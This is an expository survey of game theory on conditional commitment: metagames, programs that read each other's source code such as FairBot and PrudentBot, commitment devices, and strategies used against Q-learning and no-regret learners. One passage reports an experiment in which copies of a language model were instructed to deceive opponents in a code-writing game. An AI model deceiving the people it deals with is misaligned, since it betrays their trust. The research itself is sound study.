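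Bell thinks metagames may be more useful for negotiations between parties who don't trust each other, and Harris reported that Rapoport privately held the same opinion. Howard applied metagames to the Vietnam War, treating escalation as defection. In Howard's account, peace required one side to adopt tit for tat. The other side had to refrain from escalating against tit for tat, but escalate against a side that always escalated. Both policies had to be credible. Howard didn't say which side should adopt which policy, and Bell suspects that the negotiators would care a great deal about that.

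Bell would rather have the sixteen responses than the four rules. With the standard payoffs, if B uses DDCD and A mistakenly always cooperates, B gets 5 and A gets 0. If A uses the mirror policy and B mistakenly defects, both get 1. So if only one player makes a mistake, A can end up with 0, but B always gets at least 1.

A table of fixed rules also leaves out much of what happens in a negotiation. Taylor mentions bluffing, learning and the lower value people place on later rewards. Howard's later work on drama theory moved closer to negotiation by letting the parties' preferences and options change under the pressure of talks before the game. He sets the theory out formally in *Drama Theory and Its Relation to Game Theory. Part 2*.

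### Players of equal standing

Howard's construction always puts one player a level above the other. Taylor points out that when each player's rule is to cooperate if and only if the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, so the rules don't determine which outcome occurs.

Ishii fills this gap by giving each player a belief about the other's action as well as a rule for responding to it. Ishii allows a combination of rules and beliefs only if the beliefs turn out to be true. Two mirror players who each believe that the other will cooperate do cooperate, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. But Ishii proves that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives both players at least their security levels. In Chicken, this condition leaves the same three outcomes as Howard's test.

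Vanessa Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy instead lets the players respond to each other until their behaviour settles into a stable pattern. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, describes it as an informal summary of work in progress. At the first level, it works like this:

1. Each player chooses a rule for responding to the other's action, possibly at random.
2. Starting from any pair of actions, both players repeatedly respond to each other's latest action.
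3. Over many repetitions, each pair of actions comes up a certain share of the time.
4. The pair that the players actually play is a random draw with these shares as its probabilities.

Kosoy requires each rule to include at least one action that has some chance of being chosen whatever the other player does. This ensures that the long-run shares don't depend on the starting point. The plain mirror policy breaks this requirement. Two mirror players who start with mutual defection defect forever, and two who start with one cooperating and one defecting swap actions forever.

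A slightly forgiving mirror policy solves the problem. Suppose each player always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates with a defector only if ten coin flips all come up heads, a chance of 1 in 1,024. The players eventually reach mutual cooperation from any starting point and then stay there, so both get 3. A player who always defects against this rule gets only about 1.004.

Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium at this level. Kosoy excludes this equilibrium by supposing that players occasionally choose inferior rules, with the worst ones exponentially less likely, and then letting the chance of such choices shrink to zero. Some rules do as well as unconditional defection against a defector and better against other opponents, so unconditional defection is no longer an equilibrium choice. Kosoy believes mutual cooperation is then the only first-level equilibrium, but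 doesn't prove it.

Even this depends on the size of the payoffs. Kosoy notes that if mutual cooperation paid less than the average of T and S, both players would want to cooperate less often. With the standard payoffs, that average is 2.5, which is less than mutual cooperation pays, so the problem doesn't arise here. Howard's test uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so its result would be the same either way.

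At higher levels, the players respond to each other's rules, then to each other's ways of responding to rules, and so on. The process draws a pair of strategies for the level below, and repeats this at each level down until it reaches a pair of actions. Both players have the same kind of strategy at every level, so neither has to go first, and the scheme extends easily to more than two players. Howard's levels stop producing new outcomes once each player has had a turn. Kosoy leaves open whether the equilibria of the metathreat hierarchy also stop changing eventually, and whether they always avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

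*Confusions re* points out that the random draw can also link the players' actions, as if both had seen the same coin flip. In Chicken, a shared coin flip could decide which driver swerves and which goes straight, preventing a crash and giving each driver 2.5 on average. Kosoy works through only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it remains open whether two equal drivers would settle on this arrangement.

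## Programs that read each other's source code

Computer programs let both players make conditional commitments without either having to go first. Each player writes a program to choose its action, and each program receives the other's text as input before choosing. Because the text determines how the program responds to any opponent, publishing it reveals the player's reaction function. The reaction function is also binding, because a computer runs the program as written and the player can't back out after learning what the other submitted.

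In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) bases programs that read each other's source code on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has one rule: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate, and otherwise defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing its own program, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Two copies of this program are a program equilibrium, and so are two programs that always defect.

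The program needs access to its own text to make the comparison. Tennenholtz's programming language has a built-in term for this, but programmers can do the same without one by quining, which means writing code that reproduces itself.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) credits McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with independently discovering the same solution. Howard wrote the program in BASIC, and McAfee wrote it as a formula in the theory of computable functions. The two versions would defect against each other because their texts differ, and even an extra space would prevent cooperation.

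Tennenholtz extends the method to other games. If the texts match, each program plays its part in an agreed outcome. If one player submits something different, the other player's program holds that player to its security level. The players can use this method to reach any outcome that requires only independent randomising and gives each of them at least its security level.

Some of these outcomes are very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical programs could make A cooperate 34% of the time and B always cooperate. A would get 4.32 and B 1.02, and B still couldn't gain by submitting a different program.

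### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) applies the same reasoning to contracts, advertisements and hired agents, which it calls commitment devices. Each device must respond to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces, because commitments that respond to actions can contradict each other. For example, if two shops each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. This requirement also avoids the hierarchy of reactions in Howard's metagames.

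One of their examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A spouse can also choose an action privately, without a lawyer. Whatever the other spouse does, no choice earns more than hiring a flexible lawyer. If both hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

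The commitment folk theorem states that every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary commitment devices that can support any outcome giving both players at least their security levels. This includes outcomes in which the players correlate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover.

Suppose two players can each fight or yield. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, neither gets anything. The players would average 5 each if they flipped a coin to decide who yields, but they can average at most 3.125 each if they randomise independently.

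The players can flip the coin without a third party. Each can submit a number between 0 and 1, and their devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the result to decide who yields. If either player picks its number at random, the other can't affect the odds. If the players propose different lotteries, the devices fall back on punishment.

With so many possible equilibria, the players may fail to choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same contract. They expect the parties to solve this by talking first. The buyer and seller can still disagree about the price, even if both want a sale.

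### Programs that look for a proof

A program can also try to predict what its opponent will do instead of comparing texts. Simulating the opponent is an obvious method, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and every program in the chain then cooperates too. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat.

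LaVictoire and colleagues use mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate. The theorem states that if a proof system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself. The argument runs as follows:

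1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose X is provable. Then there is a proof that A cooperates and a proof that B cooperates.
3. A finds the proof about B and cooperates. B finds the proof about A and cooperates. X is therefore true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 rely only on the programs' code, so the proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true.
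5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X.
6. Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem turns the conditional statement "if X is provable, then X is true" into the unconditional statement X. Its proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of X. We have assumed that X is true if it is provable, so X is true. So if L is provable, X is true, which is what L states. We have therefore proved L, and X follows.

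Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished 2012 draft. Their source code doesn't have to be identical, so a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written in another language. The original version can search through proofs of any length, but a version with a limit on proof length also works if the limit is high enough.

Two programs do much worse if each instead cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect. They defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous. The proof is the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout.

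*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with a limited search. Swapping the two actions in either program's code produces the other program, and this symmetry implies that the two must act differently when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must be the one that defects. It gets 5, and the program that sounded more generous gets 0.

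Against an unconditional cooperator, FairBot finds a proof of cooperation and cooperates too. It gets 3, although it could have got 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

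The second proof needs a stronger system than the first. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof fails. Proving that the search must fail requires proving that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, which ordinary arithmetic can't do. PrudentBot therefore adds an axiom stating this consistency when it looks for the second proof.

On whether it is fair to exploit an unconditional cooperator, LaVictoire and colleagues compare the situation to having a cold. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

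### When the opponent reads the program first

So far, both players have submitted their programs at the same time. If a leader publishes its program first, an argmax opponent can read it and submit whichever program earns the most against it. The table gives the follower's payoff:

| Follower submits | Leader published the exact-copy program | Leader published FairBot | Leader published PrudentBot |
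|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A copy of the leader's program | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the leader's programs cooperates with a defector, so the follower can get at most 3, not 5. Against FairBot, it gets 3 by submitting any program that provably cooperates. A program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects does cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot can't find a proof of this, so FairBot defects.

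FairBot therefore gives the leader the same payoff as the mirror policy. The leader doesn't have to see the follower's action before responding, because FairBot responds to a proof of what that action will be.

The exact-copy program's main weakness also disappears when the follower reads the program first, since the follower can copy its text. PrudentBot earns the leader no more than FairBot does against a best-responding opponent. It earns more only against opponents who would cooperate regardless of what the leader does.

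A selfish leader could publish a program that cooperates with provable cooperators only 34% of the time, and an argmax opponent would still cooperate. Reading the leader's code doesn't protect the follower from this, but the follower could avoid it by publishing FairBot first, because its opponent would then have to provably cooperate to get a payoff above 1.

### Which programs yield in Chicken

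The forum post *Modal Chicken* applies proof-based programs to Chicken. It describes four of them, though its author isn't certain that the results are correct:

- **SwerveBot** always swerves.
- **NerveBot** always goes straight.
- **CarefulBot** tries to swerve only if the opponent doesn't. Two copies can't both do this, and the post concludes that both swerve. This fits a program that goes straight only if it can prove that the opponent will swerve.
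- **AstuteBot** goes straight if it can prove that the opponent would detect this and swerve in response. Otherwise, it swerves.

With the standard payoffs, each program earns the following against the others:

| | Against SwerveBot | Against NerveBot | Against CarefulBot | Against AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **NerveBot** | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **CarefulBot** | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
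| **AstuteBot** | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

AstuteBot bullies CarefulBot because it can predict that CarefulBot will swerve. The post compares this to the game in which a person takes advantage of a machine that predicts their choice. But NerveBot bullies AstuteBot without analysing its opponent. An argmax opponent who reads AstuteBot's code should submit NerveBot, and one who reads NerveBot's code should submit a program that swerves.

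If the players can choose only from these four programs and don't randomise, every equilibrium pairs NerveBot with one of the other three. The programs can read each other perfectly, but this doesn't determine which player gets to submit NerveBot, and the players crash if both submit it.

Mutual swerving also becomes an equilibrium if players can submit an exact-copy program, which swerves against a copy of itself and goes straight against anything else. A player who faces this program and submits a different one gets at most 1.5. Transparency therefore adds a fair equilibrium to Chicken without removing the two unfair ones. A player who can publish first still does better with NerveBot, which gets 3.5 against an argmax opponent, than with the exact-copy program, which gets 3.

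### How much transparency cooperation needs

Players may know something about each other's programs without being able to read them in full. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs that see only a number measuring how different they are. They show that even a signal with two values, "similar" and "different", can support any outcome that gives each player at least their security level, provided the signal is the right one for that outcome.

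In one of their examples, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its program will defect with probability 2d, because the threshold is lower and the gap has grown. The other program will defect with probability d. In the example, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other defects, so the player who lowered its threshold loses about 3d − 2d = d.

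With the standard payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1. The player would then gain about 4d − 3d = d, so this equilibrium would break down. The signal could restore it by more than doubling the gap between the thresholds before adding the error, because lowering a threshold would then provoke more defection.

This approach can also make it easier to choose an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in a class of symmetric games that includes their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable measure of difference leaves only one equilibrium outcome that the players can't both improve on, and that this outcome gives them equal payoffs. In their experiments, however, randomly initialised policies trained to best-respond to each other usually ended up defecting. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random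 opponents reached partial cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues measure how cooperation changes as programs learn more about each other. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and eight programs, including unconditional ones, simulators and proof searchers. With full transparency, the equilibria include complete cooperation, complete defection and a mixture in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. The limited FairBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

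They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. With full transparency, every population reached full cooperation. Most ended up with a mixture of the limited FairBot, unconditional cooperators and a program resembling tit for tat.

In the experiments on partial transparency, a program receives a signal that gives only a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with meets a threshold, called its level of caution. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. The experiments use two kinds of signal, one based on how similarly programs behave and the other on how similar their code is.

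| Required probability | Transparency at which full cooperation becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% with signals about behaviour, 7% with signals about code |
| 80% | 48% with signals about behaviour |
| 100% | 100% with either signal |

At 80% caution, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 47%, but at 48% full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, populations usually end in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges they cycle.

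The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. The results above assume that two of the limited FairBot's proof searches fail. If they succeed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency, and cooperation still emerges at high levels of partial transparency, but without a single threshold.

Information about an opponent helps only if it reveals what the opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their program's action without changing what the other sees, the programs can't sustain any outcome beyond the ordinary game's equilibria, at least if neither player randomises. For example, if a player tests an opponent's program on a few cases before the game, the opponent can submit one that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game, so passing the tests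 is no reason to trust it.

### Strategies that language models write and read

Programmers have found it hard to use an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models offer another way to interpret code, because they can predict a program's likely behavior without a proof.

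*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models could predict the behavior of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled the other names in the code. Both figures are above the 71% accuracy that the mirror policy needs with the standard payoffs. But predicting how a program will treat an unconditional cooperator is easier than predicting how it will treat another program that reads its code.

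The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten games of ten rounds, and each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive if it helped. The researchers repeated each match ten times.

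The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. The models still adapted, since only 9.9% of their later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. But they increasingly wrote simple programs, similar to tit for tat, that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. Models told to deceive didn't earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation of evolution, populations of cooperative models and of deceptive models were both stable.

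These results show that language models can write conditional strategies, but they are weak evidence about commitment through code, because a program playing ten rounds can punish defection without reading its opponent's code. In a single round, it would have to rely on that code.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, come closer to building an argmax opponent. They give o4-mini the other player's code, ask it to write the best response, and then improve the result using error messages and scores from test games. Because o4-mini has already read the opponent's code, the finished program doesn't read it.

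This method quickly found the best outcome in three games where both players always receive the same payoff, but its results were unstable in a more complicated foraging task. Lin and colleagues didn't test it on the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, where the players' interests conflict. A perfect version of the method would cooperate with a published FairBot and swerve for a published NerveBot.

Glass dispenses with code and lets players submit strategies in ordinary language. In each round, one player either splits 60 units of money equally or takes it all, after a language model has read both strategies and decided what the player's strategy requires. Every pair plays both roles. Because extra money is worth less to a player who already has more, their combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

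| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Take from a player who shares | 7.55 |
| Both share | 6.87 |
| Both take | 4.11 |
| Share with a player who takes | 3.43 |

Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies. It scored 59.06 in total, compared with 48.08 for always sharing and 40.43 for always taking. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and two other models made the same decision as it did in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

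When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as they seemed to be for two FairBots. No theorem determines which one Mirror will do, so the outcome depends on the judge, which chose sharing.

A strategy called Cooperation Coalition came second with 59.01. Like PrudentBot, it exploits unconditional cooperators. It would have won if not for Chivalry, which treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator and therefore took from Cooperation Coalition.

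Glass also simulated 2,000 populations with different starting mixtures of the nine strategies. In about 80% of them, Cooperation Coalition prospered and unconditional cooperators almost died out. In the rest, Chivalry protected the unconditional cooperators and Cooperation Coalition nearly disappeared. Whether a strategy benefits from exploiting unconditional cooperators therefore depends on which other players can read it. With the standard payoffs, PrudentBot gains 2 points by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, but it loses 2 for each other player that defects against it in response.

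## Bully and Godfather against learning opponents

In the cases so far, the follower usually knew the leader's rule before it acted, because the leader had announced it or published its code. Many opponents instead have to infer the leader's rule from their own payoffs. Littman and Stone ran an early test of whether a leader can still influence such an opponent. They matched two leader strategies, Bully and Godfather, against programs that learn by trial and error.

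### The learners and the leaders

The programs used Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions pay. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, Q(x, b), of the total payoff it can expect from taking action b in situation x and choosing well afterwards. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q(x, b) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, b) + α × [payoff + δ × max over b′ of Q(y, b′)].

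Here y is the learner's next situation. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimates change, and the discount factor δ sets how much a payoff next round counts compared with the same payoff now. Littman and Stone set α to 0.1 and δ to 0.9. Their learners took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise, so they kept testing both actions.

One learner, Q0, has no memory and keeps one estimate of the value of cooperating and one of defecting. The other, Q1, remembers its own previous action, so it can learn that cooperating is worth more after it has cooperated than after it has defected.

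Bully plays the same action in every round. Write v(a, b) for the leader's payoff and u(a, b) for the follower's. Bully's action is

argmax over a of v(a, b\*(a)), where b\*(a) = argmax over b of u(a, b).

The inner argmax finds the follower's best reply to each fixed action. The outer argmax picks the action that earns the leader the most, given that reply. Bully therefore always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always goes straight in Chicken.

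Godfather makes a conditional commitment. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, which in both games means mutual cooperation. It then follows these rules:

1. In the first round, cooperate.
2. If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, take the action that holds the opponent to its security level.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is tit for tat, which Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In Chicken, it punishes the opponent by going straight, even though it would do better to swerve if the opponent goes straight again. In both games, Godfather is the mirror policy delayed by one round.

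### What happened

Each pair of strategies played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. They repeated each match 100 times. The table shows what each strategy earned per round against the two learners.

| Strategy | Prisoner's Dilemma, against Q0 | Prisoner's Dilemma, against Q1 | Chicken, against Q0 | Chicken, against Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 1.202 | 1.198 | 3.375 | 3.374 |
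| Godfather | 1.383 | 2.947 | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| Q0 | 1.179 | 1.169 | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| Q1 | 1.156 | 1.204 | 2.535 | 2.868 |

Bully did best in Chicken against both learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only Godfather playing Q1 came close to the mutual cooperation payoff.

Random exploration accounts for the small shortfalls. A learner that chooses at random 10% of the time takes the wrong action 5% of the time. If it otherwise always swerves, Bully should earn 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375 in Chicken. If Q1 otherwise always cooperates, Godfather should earn 2.9475 in either game. The results match these figures almost exactly, so the learners had fully learned to swerve against Bully and to cooperate with Godfather.

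Littman and Stone also tried two easier games. In one, cooperating is always better, and every pairing cooperated. In the other, called assurance, each player wants to match the other's action, and both prefer to match by cooperating. Bully earned 2.85 there against either learner by always cooperating. Godfather earned 2.805 against Q1 but only 1.387 against Q0. Godfather and Q1 were the only pair to settle on mutual cooperation in all four games.

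### Why a delayed reaction needs memory and patience

Godfather replies to a defection in the next round, so Q0 can't connect the reply to the action that caused it. When Q0 compares cooperating with defecting, Godfather's current move is already fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting therefore looks better by 2 points if Godfather is cooperating and by 1 if Godfather is punishing.

Yet Godfather did almost as well against Q0 in Chicken as against Q1. Littman and Stone found that every few dozen rounds the learner tries going straight, does well at first, and then returns to swerving once the punishment has lowered its estimate of going straight. The payoffs help explain why Godfather works in Chicken but rarely in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A driver facing a punishing Godfather gets 1.5 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so even a learner that looks only at the current round has a reason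 to swerve, and swerving ends the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in assurance, the best immediate reply to punishment is to keep defecting, which prolongs it.

Q1 remembers exactly what Godfather's next move depends on. It still has to care enough about the next round. Against tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower that has just cooperated has three plans to compare:

| Follower's plan | Payoffs | Total when δ = 0.9 |
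|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 |
| Defect from now on | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 |

Cooperating is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and permanent defection is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

To rule out alternation, compare two rounds at a time. Cooperating twice is worth R + δR, while defecting and then making amends is worth T + δS. Cooperation is at least as good if

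δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

The follower must meet both conditions, so it needs a discount factor of at least 2/3. Q1's was 0.9, well above this minimum. In Chicken, the same formulas give thresholds of 1/5 and 1/3, so Godfather can influence a much less patient follower there. The original mirror policy requires no patience from the follower, because the leader responds within the round.

### Exploiting a learner without memory

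Littman and Stone suspected that some strategy could do better than tit for tat against the learner Q0 by teaching Q0 to cooperate, exploiting it for several rounds, and then teaching it again. This would require detailed knowledge of how Q0 updates its estimates.

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin worked out such a strategy in *Strategizing against Q-learners* (2024). Their learner also has no memory, and it ignores future payoffs. The strategic player knows the learner's formula and sees every move, so it can track the learner's estimates and calculate how each of its own actions will change them. It then plans its moves by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of later positions.

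When two of these learners played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 95% of the time. Replacing one with the strategic player cut cooperation to 60%, because the strategic player defected while getting the learner to cooperate. The strategic player's discounted payoff rose from 0.1041 to 0.2051.

The learner is vulnerable because it updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. Suppose its estimate is 3 for cooperating and, after an earlier punishment, 1 for defecting. With the learning rate of 0.05 that Arslantas and colleagues used, each payoff of 0 lowers the estimate for cooperating by only 5%. The leader could defect about 20 times in a row before that estimate fell below the one for defecting.

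Littman and Stone's learners without memory ended up defecting, but the 95% figure also shows that such learners don't always do so. Memory can make cooperation more reliable. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners playing copies of themselves can converge on Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after a round in which both players did the same thing and defects otherwise. Q1 remembers only its own action, so it couldn't represent this strategy, and two Q1 learners mostly defected.

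### No-regret learners defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the newer theory replaces Q-learning with a broader class of learners, defined by how well they perform in hindsight. After n rounds, a learner's regret is the difference between what it could have earned by playing its best single action throughout and what it did earn:

max over b of [u(a₁, b) + … + u(aₙ, b)] − [u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(aₙ, bₙ)].

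A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the leader does. Such learners are easy to build. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes one called exponential weights, which is more likely to choose an action the more that action would have earned so far. After n rounds with k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n).

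The formula for regret holds the leader's actions a₁, …, aₙ fixed while it varies the learner's. It therefore makes the same assumption as a player who best-responds to actions instead of rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out lasting cooperation:

1. Whenever the learner cooperates, defecting against the same action would have paid it 2 more if the leader cooperated and 1 more if the leader defected.
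2. If the learner cooperates in a share x of rounds, its average regret is therefore at least x.
3. Average regret shrinks to zero, so x does too.

With exponential weights and the standard payoffs, the learner can be expected to cooperate in at most 8.3% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.83% of the first million. If the learner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the leader's average payoff is at most 1 + 4x, which falls towards 1 as play continues. Neither tit for tat nor an extortionate strategy can prevent this.

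Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that it is absurd to judge tit for tat by a regret measure that holds the opponent's moves fixed. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, each has a regret of 2 per round on the standard payoffs, because defecting against the same run of cooperation would have earned 5 per round instead of 3. But the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

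One remedy is to let the opponent's actions change in the comparison too, a standard called policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some cases any play that does well on policy regret does badly on ordinary regret, and vice versa. A follower facing tit for tat is in this position, since it has ordinary regret of 2 per round if it always cooperates, but earns only 1 per round if it always defects, when it could have had 3.

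Liu and colleagues develop a version in which the learner compares itself with whole strategies that may respond to past play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players do well by this measure, but no learner can do well by it against every possible opponent. For example, a learner that tried defecting once could never recover against an opponent that punishes any early defection forever. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the players can react to differences in the distant past. Even then, doing well by the measure doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect have nothing to regret, since neither could have changed the other's behaviour.

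### The Stackelberg value and how to exceed it

A no-regret learner is easier to lead in Chicken. If the leader always goes straight, the learner loses 0.5 each time it also goes straight, so it must eventually swerve almost every time. If the learner uses exponential weights, the leader can expect an average payoff of at least 3.21 over 10,000 rounds and 3.47 over a million.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version of this result. A leader who knows both players' payoffs can earn an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a fixed action or a fixed random mix of actions. It plays that action or mix, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best for the learner. Every other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can use other replies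 in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is dominated, which excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in that game the leader can secure its Stackelberg value of 1 by defecting.

The guarantee is for a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners' actions can become correlated in ways that hurt the leader.

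Deng and colleagues show that, against some learners with three actions, a leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour over time. In their example, the leader's payoff is listed first and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the bottom-right outcome. But if it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the leader loses 2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

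Now suppose the learner nearly always picks whichever action would have earned the most so far, as exponential weights eventually does. Deng and colleagues call such learners mean-based. Let ε be 0.02 and the game last 1,000 rounds:

1. The leader plays top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on left, whose running total reaches 10. The total for middle is −500 and for right it is 0.
2. The leader switches to bottom. After 10 rounds, the total for left has fallen to 0, and the learner moves to right.
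3. Middle is now the best reply, but its total needs the rest of the game to climb back to 0. The learner stays with right, and the leader earns 2 in each of the last 490 rounds.

The leader averages about 0.98 per round instead of 0. The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have done much better over the whole game.

The stricter standard of no *swap* regret prevents this. A learner meets it if it couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, the learner played right only while the leader was playing bottom, so it would have gained 490 by playing middle instead. A no-swap-regret learner would change to middle.

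Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. Because the learner has no swap regret, each action b it plays is very nearly a best reply to the leader's mixture of actions in the rounds where it plays b. The leader can't earn more than its Stackelberg value from a mixture to which b is a best reply. This limit holds for each of the learner's actions, so it also holds for the leader's average over the whole game.

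*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that a learner needs low swap regret to be safe from manipulation in every game. Hartline adds that this protection can take a long time to appear in games where a little learner regret gives the leader a large gain.

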